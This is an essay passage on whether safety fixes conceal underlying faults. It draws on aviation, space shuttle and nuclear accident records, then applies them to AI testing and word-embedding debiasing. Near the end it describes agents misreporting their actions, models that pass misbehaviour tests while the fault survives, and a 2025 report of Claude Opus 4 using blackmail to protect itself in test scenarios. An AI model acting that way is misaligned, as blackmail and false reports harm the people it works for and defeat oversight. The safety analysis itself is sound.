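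Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for runaway trim and, a few days later, told them about MCAS. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing changed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault and apparently did cut the power. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that they later switched the power back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

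### The fix and the commercial pressure

Some of the danger came from MCAS itself and would have existed to some extent even if Boeing had not been in a hurry. MCAS masked a change in the aircraft's handling, so pilots on a normal flight would have had no sign that the software was there. When it malfunctioned, crews who had never heard of it could easily mistake it for speed trim.

Commercial pressure better explains what Boeing left out of the manual and the training. Managers also rejected an engineer's request in 2013 for a computed airspeed reading that crews could compare with the measured one, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The year before, the company had cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money. Cost is a weaker explanation for the reliance on one sensor, because the aircraft already had a second.

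Comparison with the tanker helps separate the two causes. Boeing had made the same kind of fix there with several more protections, so a software fix did not have to be this dangerous. But the software also let managers keep to their schedule in a way that few people outside the company could assess. Without it, Boeing would have had to change the shape of the aircraft or persuade the FAA to accept its handling, and either would have drawn attention to the problem.

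Of the critics' four links, the record most strongly supports the claim that weaknesses stay hidden, and gives some support to the claim that organisations learn later. The Lion Air flight that landed safely was a near miss, and the next crew never heard how their colleagues had survived it. The records give little reason to think that people watched less because they trusted MCAS. The pilots were not neglecting a system they knew about, and the FAA had reduced its scrutiny through a general policy of delegation. Boeing may have accepted more risk because MCAS allowed it to keep an engine layout that had failed to meet the handling rules.

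The investigations cannot determine how many crews would have coped. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesia's investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on poor training and maintenance as well as the aircraft's design. The NTSB has stressed that its report on Boeing's assumptions does not analyse what the accident pilots did.

### Challenger and the backup seal

Each of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of several segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the hot gas inside. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known for years that hot gas was damaging the O-rings.

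After years of studying the records, Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people involved had largely followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed that the launch was safe. She rejected the obvious explanation that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, people came to believe the launch was safe by repeating the same steps many times. A sign of danger appeared, NASA acknowledged it, engineers studied it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Its safe return was then used as evidence for the next decision.

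Tests in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, showed that the pressure at ignition bent the joint and opened the gap that the O-rings were supposed to seal. Some NASA engineers objected to the design, but the group responsible for it concluded from further tests that the joint would hold. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring, the ring in each pair that gas would reach first, to a depth of 0.053 inches, although the design allowed for no erosion. The engineers adjusted the putty that shielded the rings, and the flights continued.

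After more erosion in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most about 0.090 inches from a ring. In a test, a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. The engineers now expected some erosion and accepted it within that limit. NASA described this as a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the point of failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that if a bridge is not supposed to crack and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor at all.

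The secondary O-ring made this reasoning more persuasive. In 1980 NASA officially classed the joint as having a backup. It withdrew that status in December 1982 because the secondary ring might lift out of position when the joint bent. From then on, NASA's official view was that the failure of one seal could destroy the shuttle. Many engineers still counted on the secondary ring. They argued that the joint took a fraction of a second to bend, and that if the primary ring failed, it would fail early enough for the secondary ring to seal. This was a serious technical argument, but it also made damage to the primary ring easier to tolerate.

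On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through a primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint and damaged the secondary ring behind it. Engineers concluded that the backup had worked and that a leak test before launch had failed to reveal a badly seated primary ring, rather than treating the damage as a warning that both rings might fail. NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction for every later flight up to and including Challenger's last.

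The leak test for the space shuttle's booster joints was a safeguard, but it probably contributed to the damage. Technicians pumped air between the two O-rings in a joint, and at higher pressures the air could blow holes in the putty that protected them. The Rogers commission found damage in the joints between booster segments on only one of the first nine flights. After technicians raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights had such damage.

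On the evening before Challenger's launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature at any previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Gas had leaked past a primary ring on that cold flight, but also on one at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. One of their written reasons was that the secondary ring would seal if the primary ring did not.

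Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had been asked to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove that it was safe. Vaughan adds that NASA always questioned contractors' figures aggressively. The engineers were contradicting the case for safety they had made before earlier flights, and they had no firm numbers to support their new position. NASA's usual demand for rigorous evidence therefore made it harder for them to argue against launching.

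The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, although better evidence was available. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above.

Challenger supports the claims about hidden weaknesses and late learning. Engineers inspected the boosters after each flight and measured the erosion, but the secondary O-ring obscured how serious the damage was. The case contradicts the claim that people watch less, because the engineers watched the O-rings closely and still accepted the damage. It gives some support to the claim that people take more risk, since Thiokol used the secondary ring to justify a launch in colder conditions than ever before. Schedule pressure also encouraged the launch, and how much each factor contributed cannot be determined from the records.

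### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 is better evidence about lost practice. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The plane was still flyable, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

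France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot on Air France Flight 447 had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never showed any sign of recognising the stall. When the measured speed became very low, the computer rejected the sensor data and the warning stopped. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall.

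This record comes closest to supporting the claim that people watch less, though the problem was more a lack of practice than a lack of attention. Automation had made manual flying at high altitude so rare that the airline had hardly prepared its pilots for it. But the BEA also examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost reliable speed readings, and all had landed safely.

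### Selection and hindsight

The main objection to arguing from disasters is that few people have heard of the flights where drift did not end in failure. Accident investigations therefore cannot show how often drift does end in failure, as Barkett and colleagues concede of their own cases.

Accident reports alone cannot show whether dismissed warnings predict disaster, because they leave out the projects that succeeded. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 engineering projects end in disaster, and that managers had dismissed a warning in nine of those 10. If managers had also dismissed warnings in 500 of the 990 successful projects, about 1.8% of the projects with a dismissed warning would have failed, compared with 0.2% of the others. But if managers had dismissed warnings in 900 of the successful projects, the failure rate would be about 1% with or without a dismissed warning.

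Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests that normalised deviance is common, but if it occurs in nearly all organisations, it cannot alone explain why a few have disasters.

Hindsight is a separate problem. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Kroll and colleagues are open to the charge of hindsight bias when they argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were "well-known beforehand". The engineer's question about a single MCAS sensor was one of many technical questions about a new aircraft in 2015. It looks prophetic now, while most of the others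 have presumably been forgotten because nothing came of them. The simulator evidence was also mixed, since one of the two test pilots responded in about the time Boeing had assumed.

Still, some of Boeing's choices look poor even without knowing about the crashes. Before certification, the company knew that a slow response could be catastrophic, and under the FAA's existing general guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Comparing two sensors already on the aircraft would have cost little relative to the expected loss from a crash that the check could prevent. By that measure, relying on one sensor was a mistake in 2016.

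The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 also partly tested Vaughan's theory. Vaughan had argued in 1996 that the causes of the Challenger decision lay in NASA's organisation and would remain after individual managers left. Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Investigators found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the missions for which they had pictures, and that NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. Because Vaughan's argument came before the accident, this is better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards, but it still comes from an organisation that people studied because it had failed.

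### What the repairs achieved

MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, and the space shuttle's booster joints both stayed in use after engineers redesigned them. Boeing described the main changes to MCAS in its statement on the Lion Air investigation. They made the software much more like the version on Boeing's KC-46 tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX after the repair |
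|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which must agree |
| Response to a false reading | At most one movement per activation | Repeated activation | At most one activation |
| Pilot's control over it | Pulling back on the stick turns it off | Pilots must cut the power to stop it for good | Pulling on the control column can always overcome it |

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. The agency required the new software, changes to wiring and crew procedures, and a working alert for when the two sensors disagreed. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid. The European regulator found in its own flight tests that the aircraft was stable even without MCAS. The original software had therefore exposed passengers to serious danger to correct a much smaller problem.

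By the end of 2024, the repaired Boeing 737 MAX had flown for four years without a fatal crash, in a fleet several times larger than the one regulators had grounded. The improvement is too large to attribute to luck, though nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the training. Like cockpit terrain and collision warnings, the repaired MCAS suggests that a well-designed technical fix can keep most of its benefit.

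NASA's redesign of the booster joint also worked. Engineers added a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that kept the joint from opening. The shuttle flew 110 more times, and no booster joint failed.

Neither redesign fixed the organisational problems at NASA or Boeing. NASA later lost Columbia to a different problem that it had come to tolerate. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX that had left Boeing's factory a few months earlier. Nobody died. The NTSB found that factory workers had failed to reinstall four bolts, and blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

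## Accident investigations in nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry tried to change its habits as well as its equipment, and its record since then gives some idea of how much such changes can achieve. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

A reactor stays dangerous after it shuts down because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The fuel has to stay under water, and the plant has to keep removing the heat. All the cases below concern an actual or threatened loss of that water or cooling.

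### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor had first run only a year earlier. Within seconds, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

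The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, gives the fullest account. A light in the control room went out when the valve lost the electrical power that opened it. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve, which was stuck open. According to Charles Perrow, the plant had added the light only recently, because such valves had given trouble before. The light was meant to guard against this kind of failure, but it helped to conceal it.

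The operators had another clue in the temperature of the pipe beyond the valve, which reached 285°F. Under one of their procedures, a reading of 200°F meant the valve was open. But the valve, or another near it, had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high readings.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

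Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators soon switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank with a cushion of steam at the top. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill with water, because they would then lose control of the pressure. With the valve at the top of the tank stuck open, water rose in the tank while the reactor was emptying, so the operators concluded that the system had too much water.

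A supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a second valve, which stopped the leak. By then much of the fuel was exposed, and about half of the core eventually melted. But the containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, estimates that people nearby received an average extra dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

The Three Mile Island accident supports the critics of technical fixes less than they usually claim. The emergency cooling worked automatically, and the commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the cooling running. The containment then limited the consequences of their mistake. The operators were watching closely, but the instruments misled them and their training had prepared them for a different problem.

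Barkett and colleagues interpret the accident as a case of normalised deviance, in which years of small anomalies had turned improvised workarounds into standard practice. The operators' tolerance of the hot pipe fits that interpretation well. But the reactor had run for only a year, so the habits must have developed quickly or come from elsewhere in the industry.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

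Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, much the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so its fuel produced little heat, and the event did no damage.

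Some people understood that it was a near miss. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox proposed new instructions for operators in November 1977, and in February 1978 a manager there warned that the same mistake at full power would quite possibly uncover the core. Other staff wondered whether the new instructions might cause other problems. Nobody settled the question, and the instructions had not gone out when the accident happened 13 months after the manager's warning. An NRC inspector who had also been pressing the issue finally reached two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

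Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before Three Mile Island, and the company had not told its customers. This is strong evidence that the organisations learned late, but it doesn't show that safeguards caused the delay. The Davis-Besse event had been harmless because the reactor was at low power, not because of a safety device. Engineers understood the problem, but the operators did not get the instructions they needed.

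The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed confidence in safeguards for the industry's broader attitude. After years in which no member of the public had been harmed, it wrote, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction". It also criticised a preoccupation with equipment. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which machines must handle because people react too slowly. They had given less thought to small leaks, which leave operators time to intervene and make things worse.

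The commission, an official inquiry with access to the people involved, described an attitude that amounts to organisational complacency. But it inferred this attitude after the accident, and it had no similar industry with fewer safeguards for comparison.

### What changed, and what improved

The commission told the industry that meeting government rules did not guarantee safety and that companies must also "set and police" their own standards. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. INPO keeps the plants' grades confidential, but chief executives learn them in front of their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed INPO's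 influence largely to the companies' shared fear that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

The simulator on which the Three Mile Island operators had practised could not reproduce the conditions they faced in the accident. Companies later built simulators that copied their own control rooms. The companies also rewrote their emergency procedures, which had required operators to work out what had broken before choosing a response. Under the new procedures, operators responded to temperatures, pressures and water levels, so they could keep the fuel cool while still unsure of the cause.

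The third change was wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by following each sequence of failures that could lead to it. Suppose a reactor's relief valve opens five times a year and sticks once in 50 openings, and operators misread the situation one time in ten. That sequence will happen about once every 100 years at each reactor. In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen used this method to show that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large pipe breaks. Regulators paid much more attention to this result after Three Mile Island.

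Many measures of performance then improved. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, about one by the mid-1990s, and later none. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Better operation therefore partly paid for itself, which helps to explain why the companies kept it up.

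The absence of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is limited evidence that American reactors became safer. Excluding experimental designs such as the Fermi reactor, American plants had accumulated nearly 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) before the accident, and more than 4,500 since. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed constant and exactly one meltdown occurred, the chance of it falling in the first period would be about one in ten. The shutdown figures are more informative because shutdowns used to be common. However, neither record can be used to separate the effects of INPO, the simulators, new equipment and stricter regulation, because all of them arrived in the same years.

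### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse's good record also gave the regulator a reason to focus on other plants. In March 2002 workers there were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the reactor's steel lid, when it tipped sideways. The lid should have held it firmly. Beside the nozzle they found a hole the size of a pineapple, where acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the cooling water. The lining was not designed for that, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

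The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) traced the damage to a leaking crack in the nozzle. Engineers had known about such cracks since 1991, when they found one at a French plant. In 1993 the American industry considered whether a leak could corrode the lid and concluded that inspectors would notice the acid long before the damage became serious. The NRC agreed and encouraged companies to develop better ways to detect small leaks, but none installed a system designed for leaking nozzles.

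The inspections could not support that much confidence. Workers inspected the lid by pushing a camera through small holes around its edge, and in 1996 an engineer noted that they could see only 50–60% of it. They found rust-coloured deposits that year. The company, FirstEnergy, left the report open for almost three years and then closed it, partly because it assumed that dry boric acid would do little harm. By 2000 so much acid had built up that the camera got stuck in it, and workers used the word "mountains" in their recorded comments. They washed the lid but left deposits near the centre, and the work record listed no deviations from the plan. The company treated the washing as routine decontamination rather than a safety task.

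Acid was also spreading through the containment building. Staff cleaned the air coolers 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001 and began to schedule other maintenance around the cleaning. Filters on the radiation monitors, which had usually needed changing once a month, clogged so often that the monitors went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002.

Those monitors sampled the air to detect leaks. FirstEnergy moved their sampling points, installed extra filters to clean the air around them, and in 1999 persuaded the NRC to relax the rule that could force a shutdown when monitors were out of service. The company put much more effort into keeping the monitors running than into finding the leak.

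This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of people treating the symptoms of a weakness while the weakness got worse. It is less clear evidence against the safeguard itself, because the monitors responded to the leak repeatedly and the staff explained the signals away. A known leak from another valve made the signals easier to dismiss. After the company repaired that valve in 1999, unexplained leakage stayed at 0.15–0.25 gallons a minute, compared with about 0.06 before 1998. The legal limit for leaks of unknown origin was one gallon a minute, so neither the company nor the regulator felt obliged to find the cause.

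### How the regulator handled the deadline

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, explains why NRC inspectors missed the damage. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less. The regional office was also busy with plants that looked worse. From 2000, the NRC graded plants by colour under a new system, partly using figures the companies supplied, and Davis-Besse received only green, the best grade. The new system also kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so the leakage no longer appeared in them.

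This case provides good evidence that people watch a plant less closely when it has a good record. It was sensible for the NRC to send inspectors to the plants with the worst records, but this approach relied on a plant's record reflecting the condition of its equipment, which Davis-Besse's good record did not.

In 2001 engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found a more dangerous kind of crack, which ran around the nozzle and could cause it to break off completely. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, cracks of one kind or another had been found in all the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff wrote that the company had not justified the delay, and they prepared an order to shut down the plant. The two sides compromised on a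 shutdown date of 16 February.

GAO concluded that the way the NRC reached this decision lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance for deciding on a shutdown, so it used its guidance on licence changes, and it took more than a year to give its reasons. GAO's consultants also found the risk estimate behind the decision badly flawed. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO had overstated this estimate tenfold, and said it had estimated that the delay added 5 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, not 5 in 100,000.

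Neither estimate included the hole in the lid, because nobody knew about it. The NRC later put the chance of core damage during the plant's last year of running at about 6 in 1,000. That figure does not measure exactly the same thing as the earlier ones, but it is so much higher that the dispute over the factor of ten hardly matters. A risk assessment covers only the accident sequences analysts have thought of and the condition they believe the plant is in.

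The NRC estimated that the lid might have lasted another 2 to 13 months after 16 February. FirstEnergy's preferred date would have used about six weeks of that time. If the lid had burst, the plant's emergency cooling and containment building might still have prevented a disaster. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* states that the consequences would have stayed within regulatory limits, but GAO noted that the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had failed.

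The repairs and the two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary refuelling. In 2006 the company accepted a $28 million penalty and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about their past inspections, so it was partly responsible for the regulator's error. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations. By 2009 the NRC was satisfied that the company had dealt with its organisational problems.

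All of this happened more than 20 years after the reforms began, at the same plant that had provided the unheeded warning in 1977. The reforms had reduced the kinds of problems that companies and regulators counted, but the corrosion barely affected those counts.

### Fukushima Daiichi

At Fukushima Daiichi, on the coast north of Tokyo, the tsunami estimate was too low. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), designed it in the 1960s for waves of about 3 metres, a figure based on a tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The company cut down a 35-metre cliff and built the first four reactors 10 metres above the sea. It raised its official estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009.

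In 2002, a Japanese government panel of earthquake researchers warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake near Fukushima could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres over the site. Managers doubted the forecast and asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method further. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck the plant.

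Four days later, the strongest earthquake ever recorded in Japan cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three reactors then running shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a wave roughly 14 to 15 metres high reached the plant.

The flood disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators. Most were in basements. A few in other buildings stayed dry, but some of these were useless because the water had flooded the equipment that distributed their power. The water also disabled most of the backup batteries. The plant had plenty of spares, but one flood could disable most of them at once, a clear example of a common-cause failure. The surviving generator, which was on higher ground and used air instead of seawater for cooling, kept the fifth and sixth reactors safe, but the first three melted down.

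The first reactor had a cooling system that could run without pumps, but another safeguard disabled it. Control circuits that closed the system's valves when they detected a burst pipe also closed them when battery power was lost. The government's investigation committee found that nobody on shift had ever used the system for real, and that managers believed for hours that it was working.

A separate commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade" in 2012. It found that regulators had let companies assume that a long loss of power would not happen, and that TEPCO had resisted new requirements partly because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly blamed a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable".

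These findings support the charge of organisational complacency. But confidence in the plants led companies to install too few safeguards, which reverses part of the critics' story. If the owners had told the public that accidents were practically impossible, a higher sea wall would have looked like an admission that the plants were unsafe.

The 15.7-metre figure stands out in hindsight. The earthquake was larger than most specialists had thought possible there, and Japanese courts have disagreed about what TEPCO's managers should have known. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, and in 2025 a higher court overturned the order.

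Comparing *pL* with *c* helps here because, apart from the size of the loss, it uses only what people knew in 2008. The government later put the cost of the accident at about 21.5 trillion yen. If protecting the plant would have cost 50 billion yen, the work was worth doing as long as the chance of such a flood over the plant's remaining life was above about 1 in 430. The research panel had put the chance of a major tsunami-producing earthquake on any given stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years. Even if TEPCO had given the panel's forecast only a one in ten chance of being right, the work would still have been a good investment. It might not have been finished by March 2011, although waterproof doors and a few generators uphill would have taken less time than a wall.

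### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, further north, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had started with almost the same estimate of tsunami height as TEPCO.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of the largest tsunami | About 3 m | About 3 m |
| Height of the ground | 10 m (first four reactors) | 14.8 m |
| Estimate by 2002 | 5.7 m | 13.6 m |
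| Wave in 2011 | About 14–15 m | About 13 m |
| Outside power after the earthquake | None | One line out of five |

Tohoku Electric's planners did not trust the first estimate of tsunami height. Colleagues of Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who advised on the project, recalled that he argued for high ground because of a great tsunami in 869. The company chose a site elevation of 14.8 metres for Onagawa and kept revising its tsunami estimates as new evidence appeared. Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati, who compared Tohoku Electric with Tokyo Electric in 2014, attributed Onagawa's survival largely to this attitude to safety.

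The higher ground was nevertheless a technical measure, and it worked when the tsunami came, decades after Hirai's death, without anybody having to act. Distrust of the estimate gave the company its main reason to pay for several extra metres of height, but that distrust protected people only because the company acted on it. Onagawa is therefore a poor argument for choosing culture over engineering.

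Onagawa was also a close call. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the wave. Seawater still got in through an opening for a tide gauge and disabled two of the second reactor's three emergency generators. The plant was also helped by an outside power line that kept working, which had nothing to do with the site's height. The company may have been cautious partly because tsunamis had devastated that part of the coast in 1896 and 1933. A comparison of two plants, chosen because one failed and the other didn't, cannot show how much of the difference came from the character of the companies.

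Another comparison is Tokai, a plant south of Fukushima, where a modest technical fix, made promptly, was enough to protect the reactor. After the local government published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the owner built a taller wall around the pumps that cooled the plant's generators. The work was not quite complete when the tsunami came. Water reached one pump through a gap that workers had not yet sealed, and the plant lost one of its three generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

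### How far the lessons carry over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, rivalry between states or international institutions. Reactor safety comes up mainly in a smaller, newer group of works on domestic regulation, which are fairly optimistic. They recommend an expert outside regulator and a requirement that developers show that risks stay below preset limits, as nuclear operators must. One proposes that developers decide in advance which events they must report, so that nobody can later dismiss a near miss as too minor. A similar rule might have helped at Davis-Besse.

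The reviewed works also note that AI, as software, is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that it changes faster, that private companies led its development from early on, and that people disagree much more about its dangers. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts, warns against approaches that failed and makes ambitious policies easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but the review only describes what scholars have proposed. It does not test whether a rule borrowed from nuclear power would make AI safer.

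Of the nuclear industry's safety practices, probabilistic risk assessment probably transfers worst to AI. It requires a list of the ways a system can fail and a rate for each. Nuclear engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and even they left the hole at Davis-Besse out of their calculation. An AI model has no comparable parts list, and its failure rate in a test may not hold when the task changes. Investigators could establish why the core at Three Mile Island melted, but Barkett and colleagues argue that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why an AI system failed, or even to agree that its behaviour was abnormal.

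Peer review on INPO's model would be harder for AI developers. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies in 1979, so a company lost little by showing its mistakes to the others. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineers could learn valuable secrets during an inspection. Developers do share some of the fear that held INPO together, because a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation on all of them. They also have the advantage that they can change every copy of a model they host within hours of finding a flaw, whereas the American plants took years to rebuild their control rooms.

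The simplest lessons apply even if AI systems don't closely resemble nuclear plants. An engineer supervising an AI agent can avoid the mistake the operators made when they relied on the valve light, by checking whether a file still exists instead of trusting the agent's report that it left the file alone. A company whose monitor keeps blocking the same action can find out why before adjusting the monitor to raise fewer alarms. Safeguards that share a model, a login system or staff can fail together, as generators in the same basement can.

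## Tests of whether AI safeguards hide the faults they treat

At Davis-Besse, staff kept replacing clogged filters on the radiation monitors and did not find the leak that was clogging them. An AI developer can make a similar mistake when a model fails a test for misbehavior. The developer trains the model until it passes, but the model still misbehaves in situations the test does not cover. The good score then removes the main reason to look further. If this happens, the critics' third link, that weaknesses stay hidden, is true of the model itself.

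Training on cases like those in a test also makes the test less informative. Suppose half of a developer's models share a broad fault, and a test catches 80% of the faulty ones without ever flagging a sound one. A model that passes has a 17% chance of being faulty. The developer then trains every model on cases similar to those in the test. The training doesn't fix the fault in any model, but the test now catches only 5% of the faulty ones. A model that passes now has a 49% chance of being faulty, compared with 50% for an untested model.

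Researchers can test whether a safeguard hides a fault by fixing a model to improve its score on one measure, then examining it with another. Such experiments can show that the fault survived the fix, but not that anybody stopped looking for it, because that depends on the people who read the scores.

### Debiased word embeddings

An early example comes from word embeddings, which much language software relied on before today's large models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from a large body of text so that words people use in similar ways have similar lists. The lists also reflect stereotypes in the text. An embedding built from Google News articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

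In 2016 the computer scientist Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to measure this bias and a way to remove it. Subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he" gives a direction, and a word's bias is how far it lies along that direction:

*bias(w) = w · (he − she)*

By this measure, their method removed all bias from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". The embedding still worked well on standard tasks.

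To see what it could miss, suppose each word had only two numbers, one for its position between "she" and "he" and one for everything else. "Nurse" might be (−0.4, 0.7), "receptionist" (−0.5, 0.6) and "captain" (0.4, −0.6). Setting the first number to zero removes the measured bias, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain" in the second number.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether real embeddings kept this pattern. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity, without information about gender. The groups matched the words' original bias 99.9% of the time before the fix and 92.5% after it. Guessing would give about 50%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the bias of 4,000 others. The fix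 reduced its accuracy only from 98% to 89%.

Another team had built a different kind of debiased embedding, which concentrated gender information in a single number that users could drop. Sorting still recovered the original bias of 86% of the words, and the classifier correctly predicted the bias of 97%.

A program that screens job applications could therefore learn to favour men without using any explicitly gendered word. But Gonen and Goldberg did not build such a program, and some of the associations they recovered reflect ordinary meaning, since nurses and receptionists often work in the same places. The weakness was also partly disclosed already, because Bolukbasi's team had mentioned the leftover association in a longer version of their paper, but they had not measured how much of it remained.

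In 2020 a team that included Gonen and Goldberg published a better fix, which trains a simple classifier to find gender in the embedding, removes whatever the classifier used, and repeats until it finds nothing. A more flexible classifier could still recover much of the gender information. In 2021 Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that a common measure of bias in embeddings did not reliably predict bias in the applications built on them, so a score on such a measure does not establish harm or rule it out.

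Current chatbots do not use fixed embeddings of this kind, but developers still correct models by training them against a score.

### Training to the test

In 2025 Anthropic tested its models in fictional workplaces where they could protect themselves or their goals by doing something unethical. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios, according to Palat, in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?*

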